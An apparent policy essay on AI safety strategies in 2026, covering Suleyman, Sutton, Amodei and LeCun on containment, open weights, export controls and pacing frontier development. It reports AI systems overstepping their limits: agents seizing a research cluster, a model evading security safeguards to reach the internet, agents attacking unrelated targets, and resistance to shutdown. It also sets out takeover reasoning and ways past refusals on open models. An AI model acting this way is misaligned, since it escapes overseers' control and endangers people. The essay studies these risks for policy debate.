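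His alternative, humanist superintelligence, would outperform people in particular fields but have limited freedom to act on its own. His main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO solved 85% of the difficult cases published as challenges by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20% at most. A system that only suggests diagnoses has fewer ways to do harm than one that also manages a hospital's money, staff and computers. People may therefore get much of the benefit of superintelligence before anyone knows how to give a machine good motives.

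The limits are less firm than they sound. MAI-DxO coordinates general-purpose language models, so its narrow job depends on broad systems that someone still has to contain. Another of Suleyman's three examples, an AI companion that helps each user learn, act and get things done, is not limited to a narrow domain. He also recognises that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, so a company that accepted his limits could fall behind one that did not.

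Suleyman's 2026 statements put more weight on how the model behaves. On 14 September, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models. But a written rule doesn't make a model comply. Microsoft has to instil the rule in training and check that it holds outside training, which is the same problem Christiano's suggestion faces. Suleyman's approach therefore also needs alignment, although he wants the model to obey people rather than care about them.

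Two days later, in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) argued that AI systems have no feelings, consciousness or underlying motivations, and must stay that way. He criticised Anthropic for training Claude on a document that treats its moral status as uncertain. He argued that when Claude then expresses uncertainty about whether it is conscious, it is repeating its training, not giving evidence of an inner life. He feared that a system trained to believe it might have rights would act as if entitled to them, and that controlling it "may well be impossible".

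He is right that Claude's statements are poor evidence after such training. His fear about control is also plausible, since models do imitate patterns in their training text. But as the coffee robot shows, a system can resist shutdown without having feelings or believing that it has them. The document he criticises also tells Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight. Developers could test his claim by training otherwise identical models with and without the passages about moral status, then comparing how often they try to avoid shutdown.

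If Suleyman is right about consciousness, that also undermines Sutskever's argument that AI would find it easier to care about all sentient life, because the argument relies on the AI being sentient. And training an AI to regard itself as one of the beings it should protect would create the kind of machine Suleyman warns against.

### Sutton's objection to controlling AI's goals

Sutton questions the assumption, shared by all of these proposals, that people should decide what AI pursues. In a 2025 speech in Edmonton, covered in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he described attempts to align AI with people's goals as a form of centralised control. He grouped these attempts with calls to pause AI or limit its computing power, compared them to tariffs, economic sanctions and controls on speech, and attributed them all to fear.

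Sutton prefers what he calls decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines with different goals work together because each benefits, as traders do. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he similarly argued in 2023 that people manage to live together despite their differing goals, and that letting AI set its own goals need not be catastrophic.

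People can cooperate without anyone controlling everyone's goals partly because nobody is strong enough to take what they want from everybody else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine gains 5 by trading with people. It could gain 10 by seizing everything, but it would lose 8 in the fight and end up with 2, so it trades. If it becomes powerful enough to lose only 1 in the fight, seizing everything leaves it with 9, and cooperation is no longer its best choice even though its goals haven't changed.

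Sutton could answer that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as people and countries do. That might stop any single system from taking over, but it would protect people only if enough of the systems had a reason to cooperate with people too. Cooperation among agents also made the attack on Hugging Face possible. Sutton himself said that humans often "suck" at cooperation.

He also questions whether there is any control to lose. In *Richard Sutton*, an episode of the podcast *The Trajectory*, Faggella gives his position as "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". That is a reasonable description of history, because nobody controls the whole world, but people do control particular machines and can still switch off a data centre. Losing that ability would be a real change.

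Some of the disagreement is about values, not about what AI will do. Sutton told his Edmonton audience that part of humanity's role in the universe is to create intelligent machines that will design new things. Someone who shares that view may see machines that choose their own goals as a success, even if people end up with less power. Hinton, Russell and Suleyman would consider the same future a failure unless people were still safe, and Russell and Suleyman would also want people to be in charge.

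Although Sutton argues for leaving machines alone, the plan he wrote with Silver, which drew the objection about unsolved alignment, aims in part to make AI follow people's commands or care about their welfare. He may see no conflict between a user guiding an assistant and machines in general choosing their own goals. Even then, he needs a way to ensure that the assistant follows its user, which is the technical problem Russell and LeCun are trying to solve.

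## Keeping powerful AI from spreading

An assistant that reliably follows its user will also follow a user who wants to shut down a hospital's computers. If developers solve the technical problem of making assistants reliable, who has them matters even more. Suleyman discussed this problem in *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. In an interview that year with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he distinguished a model that does harm by itself from people who use a model to do harm. He thought the first danger was about a decade away and the second much closer.

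### Suleyman's argument

In the opening of *The Coming Wave*, available from Porchlight Books (2024), Suleyman argues that almost every foundational technology, from pickaxes to phones, gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads everywhere, and that its inventors have little control over this. Rowe (2025), in *From the Page*, reprints his example of Thomas Edison, who built the phonograph so that people could record their thoughts and was horrified when most of them just wanted music. In the same extract, Suleyman defines containment as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", which covers all four senses of the word.

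The P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* lists the attempts at containment that Suleyman counts as failures. People tried to stop the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving. Tokugawa Japan and the Qianlong emperor of China resisted foreign technology in general. None of this worked in the long run, but Japan kept its restrictions for more than two centuries, and anyone who wanted to delay a dangerous technology would welcome a delay that long. The general claim that foundational technologies spread is also partly true by definition, because a technology that never left a few laboratories would hardly count as foundational.

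Suleyman does recognise some partial successes. Extracts in LibraryThing's *Mustafa Suleyman* mention the bans on biological and chemical weapons, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and scientists' voluntary moratorium on human gene editing. He expects AI to be harder to contain because it has so many uses, improves so quickly, acts increasingly on its own and lets a small group do enormous damage. Even so, he told the consultancy Roland Berger, in Roland Berger's *AI and society*, that containment "must be possible, for all our sakes". Needing something doesn't make it possible, so his case rests on the ten steps he proposes:

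1. *Technical safety*: fund far more safety engineering, on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. *Audits*: check that the safety measures work.
3. *Choke points*: use scarce supplies, such as advanced chips, to slow development and buy time.
4. *Makers*: get critics to help build the technology, with controls in it from the start.
5. *Businesses*: create companies that combine profit with a social purpose.
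6. *Governments*: build technology in-house, hire experts and set standards.
7. *Alliances*: agree on something like the nuclear treaties.
8. *Culture*: share failures quickly instead of hiding them.
9. *Movements*: organise public pressure for all of this.
10. *Coherence*: make the other nine steps reinforce one another.

In *AI's Wave*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs call many of these proposals naive. They argue that Apollo had to put a man on the moon, whereas an international programme for AI safety would be more like trying to end poverty. Their objection is reasonable for the steps that need the whole world to cooperate, but weaker for choke points, since the United States was already restricting chip exports when the book came out.

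Suleyman also fears what governments might do to prevent a catastrophe. If anyone with a laptop could cause one, a government might decide to watch everyone, and he says answering catastrophe with that sort of dystopia "is no kind of answer at all". Yet he accepts that limiting the spread of AI will mean "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders", and admits he isn't always sure where the balance lies.

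### Nuclear weapons and an escaped virus

Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample to Suleyman's claim, made to Roland Berger, that technology "has never been contained". In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today, more than 80 years after the first test. The basic physics is in textbooks, but a country also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants that inspectors and satellites can often detect. The countries that already had the bomb also worked hard to stop others from getting it. This success may not last. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 may be the first of a series of crises.

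Training a frontier model resembles enriching uranium because both require scarce equipment in large facilities. The comparison doesn't extend to using a model that someone else has trained. The model's weights are a file, so a thief can copy them for almost nothing and, unlike with stolen plutonium, the owner still has the original.

It matters that model weights don't leak in the first place, because there is usually no second chance to contain them. There was one with SARS, a coronavirus that killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. Suleyman points out that it later escaped from laboratories designed to hold it in Singapore, Taiwan and China, including four times from the same one in Beijing. The escapes did not start another epidemic, because health officials could find the people who were infected and isolate their contacts. A copied file is harder to trace because it causes no symptoms,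 and the person who has it may want to keep it.

### Guarding the weights and the chips

Companies therefore have to stop the first copy from getting out. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for a law requiring developers of advanced models to protect their weights, hire people to test their defences by attacking them, and work with governments against the most capable intruders.

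A slow connection is a useful defence against the theft of a model's weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabyte a second, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes. If the company limits all data leaving the part of its network that holds the weights to 1 megabyte a second, the theft takes 23 days, which gives staff time to notice. This would not affect customers much, because the answers they need are tiny compared with the weights. Companies also have to defend against their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters.

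Export controls act earlier, by denying rivals the chips they need for training. They are possible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines essential to manufacturing them. A developer without enough good chips trains models more slowly and can serve fewer customers.

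How much these controls achieve is hard to measure. In 2023 Suleyman estimated that the weaker chip Nvidia then sold to China slowed developers there by only 30 to 50%, because they could make up much of the difference by buying more chips. He expected the ban on the next generation to hurt them far more. Amodei calls the controls a major contributor to the American lead and wants to tighten them. Some restricted chips may still be reaching Chinese companies. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under export control. China's models have kept improving despite the controls, though China might have caught up by now without them.

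### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

A company that keeps its weights secret still has to decide who may use the model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

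Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to fix as many flaws as possible before attackers had an equally capable model. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, each of which had to meet security standards before joining (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals.

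Alcolea (2026), in *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*, reports LeCun saying that anyone who blocks an AI because they think it is dangerous is living in medieval obscurantism. But independent testing supports the concern. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* ranks Mythos Preview among the biggest advances in hacking ability the institute has seen since it began testing.

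It says the same about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared the same month. One company's restraint therefore delayed only its own model. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and said some might release them without safeguards.

The restriction also gave defenders only nine weeks before Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released that model, Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

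### The dispute over open-weight models

A developer that publishes a powerful model's weights cannot later change its mind, as Anthropic could, and this is Hinton and Bengio's main objection to publishing them. Their other objection is that users can remove the safeguards. Filters, monitoring and bans work only while the company runs the model. The only safeguard in a downloaded model is its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can train that away.

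In 2023 Suleyman thought that removing it would be "pretty hard", but doing so now looks easy. AISI found that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

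LeCun, who led AI research at Meta while it was publishing the weights of its Llama models, gives three arguments on the other side. The first is that a few companies will have too much power if everyone has to get AI from them. The export controls that the US government placed on Fable 5 in June 2026 support this argument. Alcolea reports that the ban covered everyone who was not an American citizen, even Anthropic's own employees. Access returned two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Nobody could have cut off the users of GLM-5.2 in that way. But Hinton and Bengio could cite the same event, because a government that discovered a model was helping people make weapons would want to be able to cut off access.

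LeCun also argues that openness improves security because more people can look for flaws. Openness does help researchers. LawZero's experiment on models' internal activity, for example, was possible only because the models were open-weight. But flaws also have to be fixed. Users of open-source software install repairs because they want them, whereas people exploiting a dangerous weakness in an open-weight model keep the old copy when the developer repairs it.

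Finally, he argues that openness speeds up progress. AISI agrees that open-weight models have benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to anyone, and a researcher can adapt one cheaply. But people who want more time to make AI safe see faster progress as part of the problem.

Both sides could be right about different models. Suleyman, whose book proposes banning open source for powerful AI, told 80,000 Hours that he was worried about future generations of models but glad that Llama 2 was out. He suggested asking what new risk a release adds, given what people can already find online. By that test, publishing a model does little harm if it is weak or only matches others already available. The first open-weight model to cross a dangerous threshold is the one to worry about. Suleyman admitted to "a bit of a total conflict of interest", as he ran a company with a closed model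 at the time.

### How long secrecy lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how long secrecy delays the spread of AI capabilities. Researchers take the best open model, find the earliest closed model that did about as well on the same tests, and count the months between their releases. AISI did this with 70 short hacking tasks and with simulated attacks on whole networks. The research group Epoch AI tracks an index that combines many benchmarks. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives an analyst's overall judgement. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

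| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Interconnects | All years so far | General | 6–18 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | – | General, public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | – | General, private questions | 8–10 months |

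The last two rows are a reason to treat the shortest estimates with caution. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score then overstates its ability. Open models also trail further behind on long operations than on short tasks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on individual hacking problems but by nearly seven on network attacks.

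No estimate of the lag between closed and open models is nearly long enough to count as prevention, and hacking ability has been spreading quickly. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on the security company Irregular's benchmark of long hacking operations. Closed models began solving parts of it in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has since done so too. A lag of four to seven months from April would put an open model with Mythos Preview's abilities between August and November, but AISI warns that past lags do not predict whether open models can repeat a jump of that size. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already concluded in June that it was too late to reserve such abilities for defenders.

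### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a closed model does without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends the model a huge number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from distilling their models to build a competitor, but distillation is not in itself illegal.

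Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this to Fable, using its best answers to train Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability lend the accusation some support. The model was well behind the leading American systems, which would make sense if Fable's safeguards had kept most hacking answers out of the copied material. But a model can be weak at hacking for other reasons, so the tests do not prove the accusation.

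Whether Kratsios is right matters because guarding a model's weights does not prevent distillation. To prevent it, a company would have to detect customers who are harvesting its model's answers, or sell to fewer customers. If distillation explains most of the catching up, open models should fall further behind whenever a company keeps its best model from the public. If they keep pace, Chinese developers are finding the methods themselves, and restricting access will delay them less than US officials hope.

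### What a few months can buy

Today's measures delay the spread of AI, which helps only if people use the extra time. In cybersecurity, they can use it to repair flaws, which attackers then can't exploit however good their models are. But finding flaws has become much quicker than repairing them. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking reports, informing the people responsible and getting the repairs out. A published repair can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 turned Firefox repairs that users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

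Attacks are also getting cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Claude Opus 4.5 solved a set of short hacking tasks every time, at $12.50 a task. DeepSeek's model, released only five months later, did the same for $0.28 a task.

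A few months would help much less in biology. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be far harder to manage than hacking because the attacker has such a strong advantage. A software company can send a fix to every customer overnight, but a new vaccine has to be developed before anyone can receive it.

Falling costs also make it harder to avoid both of Suleyman's dangers, catastrophe and mass surveillance. As long as a dangerous model needs a data centre, a government can control it by inspecting a few large buildings. Once the weights are public and the model runs on ordinary computers, enforcing a ban would mean searching the machines of millions of people. Avoiding both dangers therefore requires acting while the model is still in the data centre, and preferably before anyone has trained it.

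## Slowing the development of more capable AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

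Bengio, Russell and more than 30,000 other people signed the letter, but Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not. Its request was fairly narrow and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), did not cover other AI research or systems already on the market. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* notes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

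Hinton, Bengio and Russell did sign the Future of Life Institute's next appeal, on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists widely agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Unlike the 2023 letter, which asked for a minimum number of months, the statement sets no date. It also leaves companies free to train stronger models that fall short of superintelligence.

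Russell told reporters that the statement only proposed requiring adequate safety measures and was not really a ban. That description is fair if the conditions can be met, since regulators treat new medicines in much the same way. But the statement does not specify who decides when scientists agree, and Hinton and LeCun have disagreed about the danger for years. A developer may also not know before a training run whether the resulting model will count as superintelligence.

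The second condition may be easier to measure. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on an institute poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% wanted work on superhuman AI either banned or suspended until it is proven safe. That figure combines two quite different answers, and the poll comes from the organisation running the campaign.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Anthropic kept training more powerful models after both appeals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published that September, Amodei (2026) explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Studying them to make later systems safe would have been like trying to understand human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He writes that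 today's models are an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

He is right about the experiments. Nobody could have watched a 2023 model argue itself into attacking a real company, as Mythos 5 did. But the 2023 letter also called on labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which did not require better models. If they had written them then, the industry might have had inspectors in place before the summer of 2026.

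Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI is increasingly used to build better AI. The other is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

Outside evidence for the acceleration comes from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the change. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that models improved nearly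 twice as fast with AI's help, which credits AI with the whole gain. But Anthropic may also have had more staff and computers than a year earlier.

The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks that was because the agents were not capable enough to do more. He worries that between March and September 2027, an equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

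The two Astra models succeeded on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, which supports this forecast's claims about ability. Taking over the whole internet would still be far harder than breaking into one network, because it would require exploiting flaws in a huge variety of equipment. The assumption that later agents will be as misaligned is less certain, because models differed widely in how often they attacked in the institute's simulated challenges.

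### Three steps

Amodei's remedy is pacing. Companies would take long enough over each model to align it and protect it, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators*: every frontier company gives a team of outside inspectors continuing, employee-like access.
2. *Democratic coordination*: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help with antitrust law.
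3. *Global coordination*: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. The other two steps depend on it, because a company that slows down needs to know that its competitors have slowed down too.

### How outsiders could verify a slowdown

The public can see whether a company has released a model, but not whether it is training another one or whether its staff are already using an unreleased model to design the next. An evaluator with an employee's access could look at records of what has been running on the company's computers, question the researchers, and compare their answers with the company's public promises.

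Amodei cites banking as a precedent. Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank to work alongside its employees. These supervisors can ask questions throughout the year and do not have to rely on the accounts the bank chooses to send.

Testing a model just before its release would miss much of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do its worst damage while only the company's staff were using it, for instance by corrupting its successor. The risk also depends on the company's habits, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the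 timing of the 2026 incidents supports the argument.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this kind of access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job. Most importantly, Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

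METR can still publish what it finds, and a publicly traded company has reasons to fear a bad report. But METR's finding about the speed of development doesn't show how METR would handle a bad report, because faster progress is hardly bad news for a company about to sell shares. Having to report that Anthropic had broken a promise would be a better test.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the specific claims a developer makes about safety. It also warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. A promise to slow development suits this method fairly well, because a claim such as "Nobody used this model for capabilities research in its first two weeks" is either true or false. Evaluators would still have to decide whether using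 the model to repair software that the researchers use counts as capabilities research.

OpenAI's commitment is weaker so far. Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different pledge, made under a White House accord.

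### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes that Congress turn much of this into law. He bases the proposed legislation on five principles:

1. *Risk assessments*: a company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing*: government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model.
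3. *Embedded evaluators*: every frontier company has to admit them.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement*: a company waits before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. *Pacing the frontier*: nobody may train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The third principle would stop a company from withdrawing the evaluators' access, which would resolve one of Gyges' objections. It would not by itself make the evaluators more independent or increase their number.

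The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same faster. Amodei treats this as a matter of degree. For years, AI companies have used models to write code that filters training data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, each model would build its successor without any person intervening or understanding what was happening. He calls this full recursive self-improvement and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt. Models can't do it yet, but he thinks they may be able to soon.

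He would set the limit by requiring a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could lengthen. Suppose that a new generation of models takes 12 months of work at today's speed, and that each generation doubles the speed of research. These numbers are invented, and the doubling is deliberately extreme. During a wait of two and a half months, the researchers keep using the previous model.

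| Generation | Time needed without a wait | Time needed with a wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 7.25 months |
| Third | 3 months | 4.25 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 2.75 months |

The wait adds about a fifth to the time the second generation takes and more than four fifths to the time the fourth takes, so it slows progress most when progress is fastest. But the three waits total seven and a half months and delay the fourth generation by only half that, because work continues during them. By the fifth generation, the older model works so fast that it finishes the next one before the wait ends. The agency's power to extend the wait therefore matters more than the wait's initial length.

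The rule would also need to define carefully which models have "significantly greater capabilities". Otherwise, a company might release a series of small improvements, none of them significant enough to trigger a wait.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but the Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may push a bill through.

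### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

The November essay also announced steps Anthropic would take before any law required them. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was too slow. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. He calls this waiting period an experiment and may lengthen it.

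Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leaders, to safety and security work. This reassignment may matter more than the delay, since it takes people away from making models more capable even after pretraining starts.

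OpenAI had already paused some of its AI development twice. On 18 August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the September pause came because an internal model had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

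All of these pauses were voluntary, and the companies set the terms. Anthropic's 14 days are far shorter than the 60 to 90 Amodei wants everyone to observe. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from competition and investors. A company that waits three months alone gives its competitors that time to advance. Amodei warns that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, and his own company's shorter wait is quite good evidence for his view.

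Outsiders also have trouble telling a real pause from a convenient one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked whether it was "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on their later training anyway. Another reader replied that an insider would expose a sham that the chief executive had announced so publicly. METR's team would be better placed to settle the question, provided it has access to the training schedule.

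### How six weeks shrink to two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the model's estimate that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

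The estimate is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run and let its research continue. Researchers can still run small experiments, find better training methods and improve existing models. When pretraining begins in January, it can use whatever they have discovered since November. Anthropic mainly loses the help the new model would have given to research during the six weeks it is late.

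Suppose the new model would speed up research by, say, 6%. Six weeks without it would then set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of work. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same delay would set research back by six weeks of work at the current speed. A delay of this kind therefore slows research more once AI is doing most of it than it does now.

Lifland considers the 14-day wait more useful, provided Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to every new model. The project estimated how much later two milestones would arrive if the waits continued as long as AI was speeding up its own development.

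| Waiting period | AI can fully automate AI research | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges. The second row also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland admits is generous. Nobody has yet seen AI fully automate AI research, so there are no past cases to check the computer model against.

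The 2 to 3 days measure only how much later the danger arrives. Amodei wanted the time to prepare for it, and he says the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If one of those fixes prevents the theft of a frontier model's weights, the six-week delay did far more good than putting off the danger by three days. But he does not say how many of the issues were serious, and there is no comparable count for alignment, where it is much harder to know whether the extra weeks achieved anything.

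### Slowing down or stopping

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's approach is far too weak. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can barely see. After the September essay, he wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, when the only safe course was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises Amodei's proposed speed from 50 to 85. Even with six more generations of Claude, the number he assumes for the sake of argument, the waiting would total only 84 days.

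If developers cannot detect dangerous capabilities in advance, any pace is too fast. Slowing down makes development much safer if tests and evaluators can detect such a capability before it does serious harm, because the company then has time to stop. The company also has to use that time to stop, and the summer's record on this is poor, since OpenAI went on testing after one of its teams had noticed the first warning signs.

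Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose its benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts the safety claim without arguing for it. Mowshowitz also doubts Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices spread to competitors who want to hire the same people. Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which pushes everyone else to go faster, as Amodei acknowledges.

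Lifland's group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The group expects that learning how to align superintelligent AI will take many years, not one or two.

Lifland also disagrees with the fifth principle, which makes progress depend on whether safety has kept up. Officials would constantly have to make disputed judgements, because people know so little about how to assess these risks. His group prefers to cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power much more easily than safety, but the cap would need regular tightening, because better methods get more out of the same computers.

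### LeCun's case against any slowdown

In his October 2026 remarks in Seoul, LeCun rejected calls for a slowdown. He expects engineers to make AI safe as it gradually improves. According to The Decoder, in 2025 he called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about the dangers of AI while building the same kind of system, and argued that current language models were overrated and heading for a dead end.

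METR's figures don't refute LeCun, because the doubling they describe is on well-specified tasks, and he already accepts that language models do well in software and mathematics. But if he is right that language models are a dead end, slowing their development would also sacrifice less than Amodei fears, since the most valuable advances would come from another kind of AI. Slowing it would still be worthwhile if the models become good at hacking faster than people can repair their software.

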